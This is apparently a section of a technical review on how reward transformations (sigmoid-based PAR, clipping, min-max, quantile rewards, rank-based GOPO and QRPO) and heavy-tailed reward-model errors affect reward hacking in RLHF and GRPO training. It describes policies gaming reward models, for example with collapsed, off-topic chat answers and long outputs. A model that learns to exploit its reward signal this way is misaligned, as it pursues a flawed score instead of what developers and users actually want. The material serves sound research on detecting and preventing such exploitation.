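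The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, trained with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The reward model was the same size as the policy and about 70% accurate. The KL weight was only 0.005. The table shows results on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each answer with the starting model's. The win rates are corrected for answer length because judges tend to favor long answers. The last column uses each run's checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

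| Reward | Win rate at the end (%) | Answer length at the end (start = 1) | Win rate of best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.00 | 1.0 | 50.00 |
| Raw scores | 0.10 | 2.2 | 70.48 |
| Standardized with running mean and deviation | 0.03 | 3.5 | 69.88 |
| Clipped to running mean ± one deviation | 0.00 | 3.4 | 70.55 |
| Min-max | 66.98 | 1.3 | 68.95 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56 | 1.7 | 72.24 |
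| PAR | 70.81 | 1.3 | 69.43 |

Training on raw scores ruined the model's answers. Asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace and defense, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "captivating cosmic threads." PAR finished highest, 3.8 points ahead of min-max, though the abstract gives a lead of at least 5 points. PAR also scored highest at the end of training on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, with 5.06 out of 10 against 4.88 for min-max and 4.56 for the starting model.

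### Why the clip failed and min-max held up

The clip limits each score to within one standard deviation of the average of recent scores. If recent scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the cap is 3. Once the policy has learned to score 3 on average, the cap rises to about 4. The policy can always earn more by scoring above its recent average, so no score is permanently above the cap. When Fu and colleagues instead used a fixed ceiling, replacing every score above 5 with 5, the win rate held up much better over two epochs (passes over the data).

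Standardization did no better. This is expected because at any given moment it is an affine transformation, which changes the effective β but leaves D ranked first.

But min-max is also affine. It subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range between the lowest and highest scores so far. In theory it can't remove an exploit any more than standardization can, yet it finished at 66.98%. The likely reason, inferred from the theory, is that min-max shrinks rewards more, because the range of the scores is much wider than their standard deviation. Dividing by a range of 20 points, for example, would make a KL weight of 0.005 act like one of 0.1. The range can also only widen, so each new extreme score shrinks all later rewards.

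Two of Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With raw scores, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. A policy pushed less strongly toward an exploit should take longer to reach it, and when they extended training to two epochs, min-max no longer worked well, while PAR still did.

Some of PAR's benefit also comes from scale. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so PAR makes the KL penalty at least four times as heavy relative to the scores. Since all the methods used the same small KL weight, the gap between 0.10% and 70.81% overstates the effect of the curve's shape. A comparison at equal KL divergence, like the one Wang and colleagues made, would show how much of the gap comes from the shape.

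### Two verdicts on the log-sigmoid

Log-sigmoid rewards beat raw scores at every KL divergence in Wang and colleagues' study but ended slightly below the starting model in Fu and colleagues' study. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions. Wang and colleagues asked which reward gives the better policy at a given KL divergence, while Fu and colleagues asked which reward holds up over one epoch with almost no KL penalty. Fu's results also favor the log-sigmoid on the first question, since its best checkpoint reached 72.24%, the highest in the table. Even its final checkpoint scored 4.82 on MT-Bench, well above the starting model.

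The reference answers probably also matter. Both studies set the log-sigmoid's reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, while PAR compares with ordinary answers from that model. If the 85th percentile is one point higher than an ordinary answer's score, the log-sigmoid starts to flatten one point later than it would with PAR's references. High above the reference, each extra point reduces the slope by a factor of about 2.7, so the higher reference gives the model being trained about 2.7 times as much incentive to keep raising its score. A log-sigmoid with PAR's references would be a fairer test of the logarithm itself.

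### Does the critic explain it?

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's success to a steadier critic. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions harder to learn, its errors make the advantages unreliable, and the policy then takes steps that are too big. In their runs, the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR than with raw scores. When they switched to GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no exploitation even with raw scores, and PAR was only slightly better in the later stages of training.

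Two theorems support the argument, but they prove less than they might appear to. The first limits the variance of the return to 1/(1−γ)² when rewards are bounded, but the PPO runs used γ = 1, for which this limit is infinite. A single final reward between 0 and 1 still has a small variance, so the intuition that bounded rewards reduce noise holds. The second theorem shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy updates among rewards whose average equals the sigmoid's win probability. For example, using that probability as the reward is less noisy than using a random win or loss drawn with that probability. Raw scores and other curves have different averages, so the theorem doesn't compare them with the sigmoid.

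Other evidence suggests that exploitation does not require an unstable critic. Standardized rewards are small, yet the run that used them collapsed as badly as the run on raw scores, although the moving average may have kept changing the critic's target. RLOO has no critic, but in the multimodal experiment with a reward for refusing, about two thirds of the answers from the model trained with it were exploits by the end. An unstable critic may well speed up a collapse that the reward model's errors make possible.

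GRPO's standardization may also help explain why PAR has little effect there. These runs used groups of five, so no advantage can exceed 2, even with raw scores. Dividing by the standard deviation also undoes much of the sigmoid's shrinking of score differences.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generators, reports that GRPO magnified small differences between reward scores, which led the generator to learn spurious features that the reward model scored highly. This exploitation began earlier with the reward model HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward, whose scores varied more within a group. Flattening the scores before GRPO standardizes them could therefore make the problem worse.

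### Saturation delays exploitation

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid are strictly increasing, so D still scores above C. They shrink the gap between the two scores but, unlike a cap, don't make them equal, and a small enough β will magnify any gap. The table applies each transformation to the four answers, with B as the reference answer for the sigmoid and log-sigmoid.

| Scores used | D's share, β = 1 | Mean true reward, β = 1 | D's share, β = 0.25 | Mean true reward, β = 0.25 | D's share, β = 0.1 | Mean true reward, β = 0.1 |
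|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 0.00 | 100% | −1.00 | 100% | −1.00 |
| Capped at 2 | 2.5% | 1.31 | 4.6% | 1.83 | 4.8% | 1.86 |
| Log-sigmoid | 2.2% | 1.04 | 10% | 1.38 | 51% | 0.46 |
| Sigmoid | 1.7% | 0.90 | 6.4% | 1.18 | 36% | 0.79 |

Both curves can do better than raw scores do at any β, so their benefit in this example is more than a change of scale. But under the sigmoid, D regains 36% at β = 0.1 and 90% at β = 0.05. D's sigmoid reward is 0.26 higher than C's, and D overtakes C once β falls below about 0.09. At Fu and colleagues' KL weight of 0.005, the same gap would multiply the odds of D over C by more than 10²². If their reward model makes errors like the one in this example, the PAR runs held up because they ended long before the policy reached its optimum.

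Fu and colleagues similarly note that exploitation may be unavoidable if training goes on long enough. In their experiments, runs with raw, standardized, clipped and log-sigmoid rewards collapsed once the average raw score passed a threshold of about 6. The PAR and min-max runs stayed below that threshold.

They also compared the reward model's predicted win rate with the judge's. The two agreed at first, but once the prediction passed about 80%, the judge's win rate dropped sharply. PAR's sigmoid reward starts near 0.5 and cannot exceed 1, so it can gain 0.3 while the predictions are reliable and at most 0.2 afterward. A raw score reaches the same point after a gain of about 1.4 and can then keep rising without limit.

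The best checkpoints provide no evidence that PAR produces a better model. They fall between 68.95% and 72.24% for all methods in the table, and PAR's is about a point below that of raw scores. A developer who monitored training with an independent judge and stopped at the right time could have used raw scores and lost nothing. PAR gives the developer a longer period in which to stop, which is valuable when such checks are expensive or infrequent.

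The peak may be unchanged partly because any function of the score must treat two answers with equal scores alike, even if one is good and the other an exploit. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tells such answers apart using the policy's internal representations of them. It finds the direction that leads from lower-scoring to higher-scoring answers in most of the batch. It then replaces answers that depart sharply from this direction, even high-scoring ones, with more typical answers to the same prompt. In training on dialogue and mathematics with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this gave better final results than PAR. But an exploit that had already spread through most of the batch would help define the typical direction, so the method seems best suited to catching exploits while they are rare.

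### The cost of a flat reward

Where a transformation's curve is flat, the policy learns little, whether or not the reward model is right. Suppose the reward model correctly scores two answers at 6 and 8, and the reference answer at 1. At β = 1, training on raw scores would multiply the odds of the better answer over the other by 7.4, while training on sigmoid scores would multiply them by 1.006.

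*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates training time to reward variance, which measures how much the scores of the policy's own answers to a prompt differ. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a 1,000-fold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

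To test this, they used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained weaker ones to imitate it. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept its ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used them to train Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with RLOO. The compressed reward had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. One of the imitations ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. The true reward rose much more slowly when they trained on the compressed version than when they trained on the less accurate models.

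For the first couple of epochs, training on an imitation of the true reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Over longer runs, the gains from the imitations leveled off sooner, and exploitation could reverse them. A compressed reward is therefore a disadvantage mainly in short training runs, when exploitation is least advanced.

In the four-answer example, the sigmoid reduces the reward variance under the reference policy from 0.83 to 0.033, a factor of 25, which roughly triples the minimum time. Part of this reduction comes from the smaller scale of the scores, which a developer can reverse by multiplying the transformed scores by a constant. But this is the same as lowering β, which also restores part of D's lead. The sigmoid's best mean true reward, 1.22, comes at β of about 0.18, and when β falls to 0.1, D has more than a third of the probability.

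A sigmoid weakens the training signal most when the scores start out far from the reference. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained video generators with a reward model that had learned to distinguish real videos from generated ones. Its scores were often so extreme that their sigmoid was close to 0 or 1 for every video in a group. The advantages shrank to almost nothing and training stalled, so the paper used clipped raw scores instead. PAR avoids this problem at the start of training by comparing the policy with its own starting model, which puts most answers near the steepest part of the curve. A log-sigmoid would keep its slope for videos confidently classified as generated, but would flatten as much as the sigmoid for videos confidently classified as real.

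## Bounding rewards when errors can be extreme

In the four-answer example, the reward model overrates a single answer. A real policy can write a vast number of answers, and the reward model may make far larger errors on some that the policy almost never writes. The KL penalty should keep the policy from favoring such answers. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail if errors don't become rare quickly enough as they get larger. They treat the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error.

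### Heavy and light tails

An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 are light-tailed. An error above 10 has a probability of about 10⁻²³, and one above 100 practically never happens. If instead the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, the errors are heavy-tailed. One in a thousand then exceeds 10, and one in a million exceeds 100.

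A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many answers, so their scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. The theorems still matter in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.

### A high average score at almost no KL cost

The main theorem starts from a heavy-tailed distribution of scores under the reference policy. Choose a threshold t and a constant c, and raise the total probability of scores above t from its original value q to c/t. Scale the probabilities of all these scores by the same factor, and shrink the rest to make room. Each of the favored scores is above t, so together they contribute at least t · c/t = c to the average, however high the threshold. The KL divergence is approximately

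(c/t) · log( (c/t) / q )

As t grows, c/t goes to zero. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so its product with c/t also goes to zero. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 when the scores follow each of the two example distributions. In every row, the average score rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and about 10 with the normal distribution.

| Threshold t | Answers above t after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal |
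|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 5,000,000 |

Since c can be any number, a policy can achieve any average score at any KL divergence above zero. Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can implement such a policy, because the score depends only on the finished text and next-token probabilities can be chosen to produce any distribution of texts.

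By a second theorem, the mean of a light-tailed quantity can rise only slightly when the KL divergence is small. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average therefore ends up no higher than under the reference policy, while the average score grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the third row of the table, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time and gets nearly all its extra score from the remaining 0.1%.

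Increasing β doesn't help when scores are heavy-tailed, because the total Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is then infinite for every β, so there is no optimal policy.

The theorem proves that these policies exist but not that training finds them. The favored answers in the third row originally had a total probability of 10⁻¹², so a run that learns from samples would almost certainly never see one. A commenter on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that developers could easily spot such extreme scores as outliers if they appeared. The person who replied concedes this for current training but worries about future methods that optimize better or are harder to inspect.

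### Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero.

If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b, the factor exp(r/β) raises the mean true reward by a/β and the mean error by b/β. When the variances are equal, half of any increase in the mean of r is an increase in the true reward.

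### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

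Random samples contain few extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, but its average score would be less than 0.03 points higher than Llama's.

This is good evidence that ordinary use of these models doesn't produce heavy-tailed scores. It is weaker evidence about their errors, which nobody observed directly. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Zhou (2026) notes in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that the study did not fit a parametric tail model or check whether such a fit was stable.

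Zhou's own tests on toxicity scores show that tail estimates can be misleading. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model appeared to change the tail index, which measures how heavy a tail is, by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Toxicity probabilities also appeared heavy-tailed, although a probability cannot exceed 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, the tails looked light.

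Changing the scale of a reward can also make its tail heavier. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power and keeping its sign. The eighth power turns 2 into 256 and 0.5 into about 0.004 but leaves the order of the scores unchanged. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as the judge. With powers of 6, 8 and 10, the judge's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy.

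The reward model ranked answers identically in all these runs, so the larger gaps alone made training more dangerous. But the runs aren't a clean test of the theorem, because GRPO's standardization normally limits the influence of extreme scores.

### Bounding each score

If every score lies between 0 and 1, an exploit that appears in one answer in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average, however much the reward model overrates it. More generally, a policy with KL divergence K can raise the average of such a score by at most √(K/2). At K = 0.02, the limit is 0.1, whereas the heavy-tailed example gained 15 points. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

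Bounding the scores also limits how much more likely any answer can become. With scores between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) varies by a factor of at most exp(1/β), so at the optimum no answer's probability can grow by more than that factor. The limit is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.005, the weight used in Fu and colleagues' main chat experiment, the limit is about 10⁸⁷, which is too large to offer any practical protection.

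Developers can instead penalize large increases in probability directly. Zhang and Li's group did this by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the policy's answers. In the third row of the table, where the probability of the favored answers grows a billionfold, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 13.8, while the KL divergence is 0.02. With the Rényi penalty, the judge's score usually rose and then leveled off instead of collapsing.

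Bounding rewards is a mistake when the extreme values are real rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips its rewards, the agent has no incentive to consider how large a huge gain or loss would be. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* predicts that heavy-tailed rewards will be more common in open-ended environments, especially when rewards depend on real-world outcomes.

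### Bounding the average doesn't work

The protection disappears if the bound applies to the average score instead of each answer's score. Suppose ordinary answers score 0 and one answer in a thousand is an exploit that scores 15,000, so the average is 15. Applying a sigmoid to this average gives 0.9999997, almost the maximum. Applying it to each score before averaging gives 0.5 for ordinary answers and 1 for the exploit, for an average of 0.5005.

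Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, maximizing a bounded function of the average score, minus a KL penalty, still leads to catastrophic Goodhart. A policy can bring the bounded term close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Higher scores then add little to the objective, so every near-optimal policy stays close to the reference policy and barely improves true reward. A rule that stops training when the average score reaches a target has a similar weakness, because a few extreme scores can raise the average to the target.

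Limiting the KL divergence to a fixed value also leaves a problem. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. It can raise its average score by making the exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by lowering the quality of its other answers. They think the true reward would then probably gain almost nothing, but they base this on a toy model and have not proved it.

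### Selecting answers above a threshold

Another way to optimize is to keep only answers that score above a threshold and keep raising the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean true reward of the selected answers then returns to the average for all answers if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, where "heavy" has a slightly stronger meaning than usual. In that case, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error unrelated to the answer's quality. If the error's tail is light enough, the mean true reward grows without limit.

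A strictly increasing transformation cannot fix the problem of heavy-tailed errors. Selecting answers with scores above t is the same as selecting those with sigmoid scores above σ(t), so the same answers pass if the threshold is transformed along with the scores. Best-of-n also picks the same answer, because it uses only the order of the scores. A hard cap does change the selection, because all answers above the cap tie and no threshold can separate them, so optimization effectively stops there.

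In KL-penalized training, applying a sigmoid to the reward prevents a policy from gaining a large reward through rare exploits while barely diverging from the reference policy. But as β, the weight on the KL penalty, approaches zero, the policy still concentrates on the highest scores. If those scores come from heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward, the policy's average true reward ends up near the reference policy's, despite the sigmoid.

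### When errors depend on quality

The theorem that light tails prevent overoptimization assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is rarely true. They use this to explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimization with small reward models, even though the reward models Kwa's group measured had light tails. An exploit may score highly because of the same features that make it bad.

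The paper also gives an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality level. The true reward V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. So the reward model is exactly right about very good answers but unreliable about mediocre ones. As the threshold rises from 1 to 4, the mean true reward of the selected answers falls from 0.74 to about 0.3. As the threshold rises further, the mean eventually approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the answers that pass very high thresholds are mostly the best of the mediocre ones. With either limit, the mean true reward no longer grows without bound.

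*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) found a similar pattern in real scores. It applied six current reward models to mathematics and programming answers, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Suppose half the answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. Then 63% of answers scoring above 0 are correct, but only 6% of those scoring above 4 are.

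Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make heavy tails more harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a strong case in which answers with low true reward tend to have the largest errors. Raising the threshold then drives the true reward to its minimum. Among heavy-tailed errors, those with lighter tails make it fall faster, so the heaviness of the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm optimization does.

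Bounding the scores can't remove this dependence. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes KL-penalized training with scores between 0 and 1, assuming that both the scores and the true rewards are spread evenly over that range. If the reward model ranks the better half of the answers in reverse, the paper's formula gives a win rate against the reference policy that rises from 50% to about 63% as β falls, then returns to 50%. The win rate drops even though no score is extreme, because the policy ends up choosing the answer that the reward model ranks first, which is only of average quality.

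## Training on ranks instead of scores

Human comparisons record which answer won but not by how much. A reward model trained on them should be better at ordering two answers than at measuring the gap between them, so several methods train on the order alone. This removes all scale errors but leaves order errors in place, so D, the overrated answer, still ranks first.

One weakness in the argument is that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores also measures how confident we should be in their order. An algorithm that receives only ranks treats a nearly certain order the same as one that is no better than a coin flip.

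### Evenly spaced advantages

GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization), which appeared in February 2026, is GRPO with one line changed. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, rank the G answers in a group by score and space the advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst. The answer with rank ρ gets

A = 2 − (ρ − 1) · 4/(G − 1)

The table applies this to the earlier group of eight answers. The formula gives even identical answers different ranks, so the figures for A and B are averages over three copies.

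| Answer | GRPO, D scores 6 | GRPO, D scores 600 | GOPO, either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (three copies) | −0.74 | −0.38 | −1.43 |
| B (three copies) | −0.20 | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.33 | −0.37 | 1.43 |
| D | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.00 |

Under GOPO, C gets a strong push even if D scores 600. D still gets the largest push, but it is smaller than under GRPO and cannot exceed 2 whatever the group size, whereas GRPO's maximum rises as groups grow.

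Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to chat, using 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared the answers of GOPO and GRPO models on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the answer that did better on most of them won. GOPO's win rate in individual comparisons ranged from 46% to 62%. The table averages the published figures over three sampling temperatures.

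| Model | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, last checkpoint | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

The advantage is small and doesn't always last. The win rate for the 4-billion-parameter model's summaries averaged 56% over the first four checkpoints and 50% over the last three.

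GOPO also needed about half as many steps as GRPO to reach the same score on held-out prompts. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it matched GRPO's final summarization score at step 100 of 200. The same reward model produced the training scores and these held-out scores, so they can't rule out that GOPO was exploiting the reward model faster. But when GPT-5 judged the outputs, the early GOPO checkpoints won 50% to 53% of comparisons with the final GRPO models, which suggests that the faster rise wasn't due to faster exploitation, at least up to that point.

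Part of the speed may come from larger updates. The mean squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and 4(G+1)/(3(G−1)) under GOPO, which is 1.71 for groups of eight. GOPO's advantages are therefore about 31% larger, which acts like dividing the KL weight β by 1.31. Choi and colleagues derive the larger updates and report that GOPO moves away from the reference policy faster, but they compare the two methods at equal numbers of steps rather than at equal KL divergence. A GOPO run with advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, which have the same mean square as GRPO's, would have separated the effect of ranking from that of update size.

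The experiments also don't test late exploitation. The judge compared the two trained models only with each other, not with the starting model, so a decline in both would not have shown up.

### Near-ties and pairwise win rates

*Pref-GRPO* addresses a different problem, which it calls "illusory advantage": GRPO's standardization magnifies small differences between nearly tied scores. Clipping the advantages would shrink the updates, but they would still move the policy toward the reward model's quirks.

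The proposed remedy is a model that compares two images and picks the better one. It judges each image in a group of eight against the other seven, and the image's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins. GRPO then standardizes the win rates as it would any other reward.

The experiments used FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, and measured how faithfully its images followed the prompts. Before this training, the model scored 61.3 out of 100. Training on scores from HPSv2 lowered this to 58.8 and produced oversaturated images, while training on scores from UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6 but made the images unnaturally dark. Training on win rates gave 69.5 and avoided both faults. It also did best on three measures of image quality that no run had trained on. However, the win rates came from pairwise comparisons by UnifiedReward-Think, a different model from the ones that supplied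 the scores, so some of the gain may come from a better judge.

The illusory advantage persists even when scores are evenly spaced. Suppose eight answers score 2.000, 2.001 and so on up to 2.007. GOPO gives them advantages from +2 to −2, exactly as it would if they scored 0, 10 and so on up to 70. GRPO also gives the same advantages in both cases, though they are smaller than GOPO's by the factor of 1.31. GOPO handles exact ties worse than GRPO does, because it ranks answers with equal scores anyway and pushes them in different directions. Choi and colleagues consider amplifying small differences a strength because they assume those differences are reliable.

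Pref-GRPO has the same problem. If the pairwise judge is consistent and always names a winner, the win rates are evenly spaced, and after standardization they run from +1.53 to −1.53. These are GOPO's advantages divided by 1.31. Pref-GRPO does change where the order comes from. When the judge has no real preference between two images, it picks at random, and random errors average out over many groups. But a consistent bias toward the darker of two equally good images would still train the generator to make dark images.

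How well a model orders a group of responses also depends on whether it sees them together. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to grade translations separately or as a group. On several test sets, mostly with human ratings, Gemini-2.5-Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly with separate grading and 70% with group grading. Random guessing would have given 40%. On a set of difficult idioms and slang, the figures were 51% and 89%. Separate grading also gave the top mark to several translations of clearly different quality, which left GRPO with nothing to reinforce. The premise that a reward model's order is reliable therefore needs checking for each model, especially on hard prompts, because every inverted pair pushes the policy the wrong way, whether training uses scores or ranks.

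### Quantiles against fixed reference answers

An answer's rank can also come from a comparison with answers that never change. The quantile reward is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher:

q(x,y) = P( r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ), with y′ drawn from π₀

This is the PAR reward with each sigmoid replaced by 1 for a win or tie and 0 for a loss.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this step calibration, counting a tie as half a win, and proves that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes the result. If m is strictly increasing, then m(r(x,y′)) ≤ m(r(x,y)) exactly when r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y), so the same share of reference answers counts as beaten before and after. The arbitrary constant C(x), the scale of the scores and any stretching of the upper tail therefore have no effect, and neither does a sigmoid applied before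 this step. D gets the same reward whether it scores 6 or 600.

In the four-answer example, the quantiles of A, B, C and D are 0.40, 0.79, 0.99 and 1.00. D's lead over C shrinks from 4 points to 0.01, because only 1% of reference answers lie between them. The table shows the KL-penalized optimum.

| β | D's share | Mean true reward if D is worth −1 | Mean true reward if D is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
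| 1 | 1.3% | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 1.80 | 2.19 |
| 0.01 | 12% | 1.64 | 2.48 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | −1.00 | 6.00 |

At β = 0.1, raw scores would give D practically all the probability, while quantiles give it about 4%, and the policy's mean true reward is 1.67. With quantiles, D's lead is so small that the KL penalty keeps the policy from favoring such a rare answer. D overtakes C only when exp(0.01/β) exceeds 20, meaning β is below about 0.0033. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that when D really is the best answer, the policy mostly misses it unless β is tiny.

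These figures are somewhat flattering, because the example has only four answers and ties are common. If ties count as half a win, D's lead over C is 0.105, D's share at β = 0.1 is 11%, and D overtakes C at a β of about 0.035. A language model rarely writes the same text twice, so it is more realistic to treat A, B, C and D as four large classes of distinct answers. The quantiles of the reference policy's answers are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if exploits fill the top share p, their share at the optimum is approximately

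1 − exp(−p/β)

Training on quantiles protects well against rare exploits but poorly against common ones. With p = 1%, exploits make up 10% of answers after training at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 0.005. With p = one in a million, they make up only 0.02% at β = 0.005, however high their scores. When β is small, training can make an answer at most about 1/β times as likely as it was. That limit is 200 at β = 0.005, compared with about 10⁸⁷ for an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1.

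But near-ties cause a different problem here. The quantiles always fill the range from 0 to 1, so every prompt gets the same amount of optimization, with a KL divergence of about log(1/β) − 1. The policy therefore moves as far on a prompt where all the reference answers are equally good as on one where they differ greatly.

### Training with quantile rewards

The even spread of quantiles has a practical benefit. The total Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is normally impossible to compute, but for quantiles it is β(exp(1/β) − 1) on every prompt. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use this to train a policy by ordinary regression. Their method, QRPO, minimizes the square of

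q(x,y) − β · log Z − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Each answer thus has a fixed target. At β = 0.1, an answer that beats all the reference answers should become about 10 times as likely, and a median one about one-fifteenth as likely. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating Z from raw scores instead would take around 10⁴⁰ samples at this β if the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

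The paper compares QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of answers. REBEL fits the raw score difference, while DPO and SimPO use only which answer scored higher. Each method had 225 training runs across models, datasets and settings. The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate for each method's best run.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback data | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback data |
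|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

The comparison between QRPO and REBEL is the most informative one for ranks against scores, because both methods train toward the same kind of KL-penalized optimum. QRPO leads by 4 to 10 points, but it also learns from single answers instead of pairs, so the quantiles may not account for the whole lead.

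In experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, the reward model, ArmoRM, had been trained to avoid favoring long answers. Policies trained with QRPO and REBEL showed little preference for long answers, but those trained with DPO and SimPO favored them, even though ArmoRM had labeled their pairs. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that reducing ArmoRM's scores to a winner and a loser lost its correction for length. If so, the sizes of the scores held useful information, and a quantile keeps more of it than a single comparison does.

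These experiments provide little evidence about exploitation of the reward model. In the setting with the best results, β was 0.003 and the policy learned from a fixed set of answers written by a stronger model, so it could not search for its own exploits.

Balashankar and colleagues ran a closer test in InfAlign, training small PaLM 2 models with PPO on reward quantiles estimated from 100 reference answers per prompt. They compared methods at equal KL divergence. Quantiles gave higher win rates than raw scores on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best alternatives on summarization. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the responses, so the test would miss errors that come from the labels.

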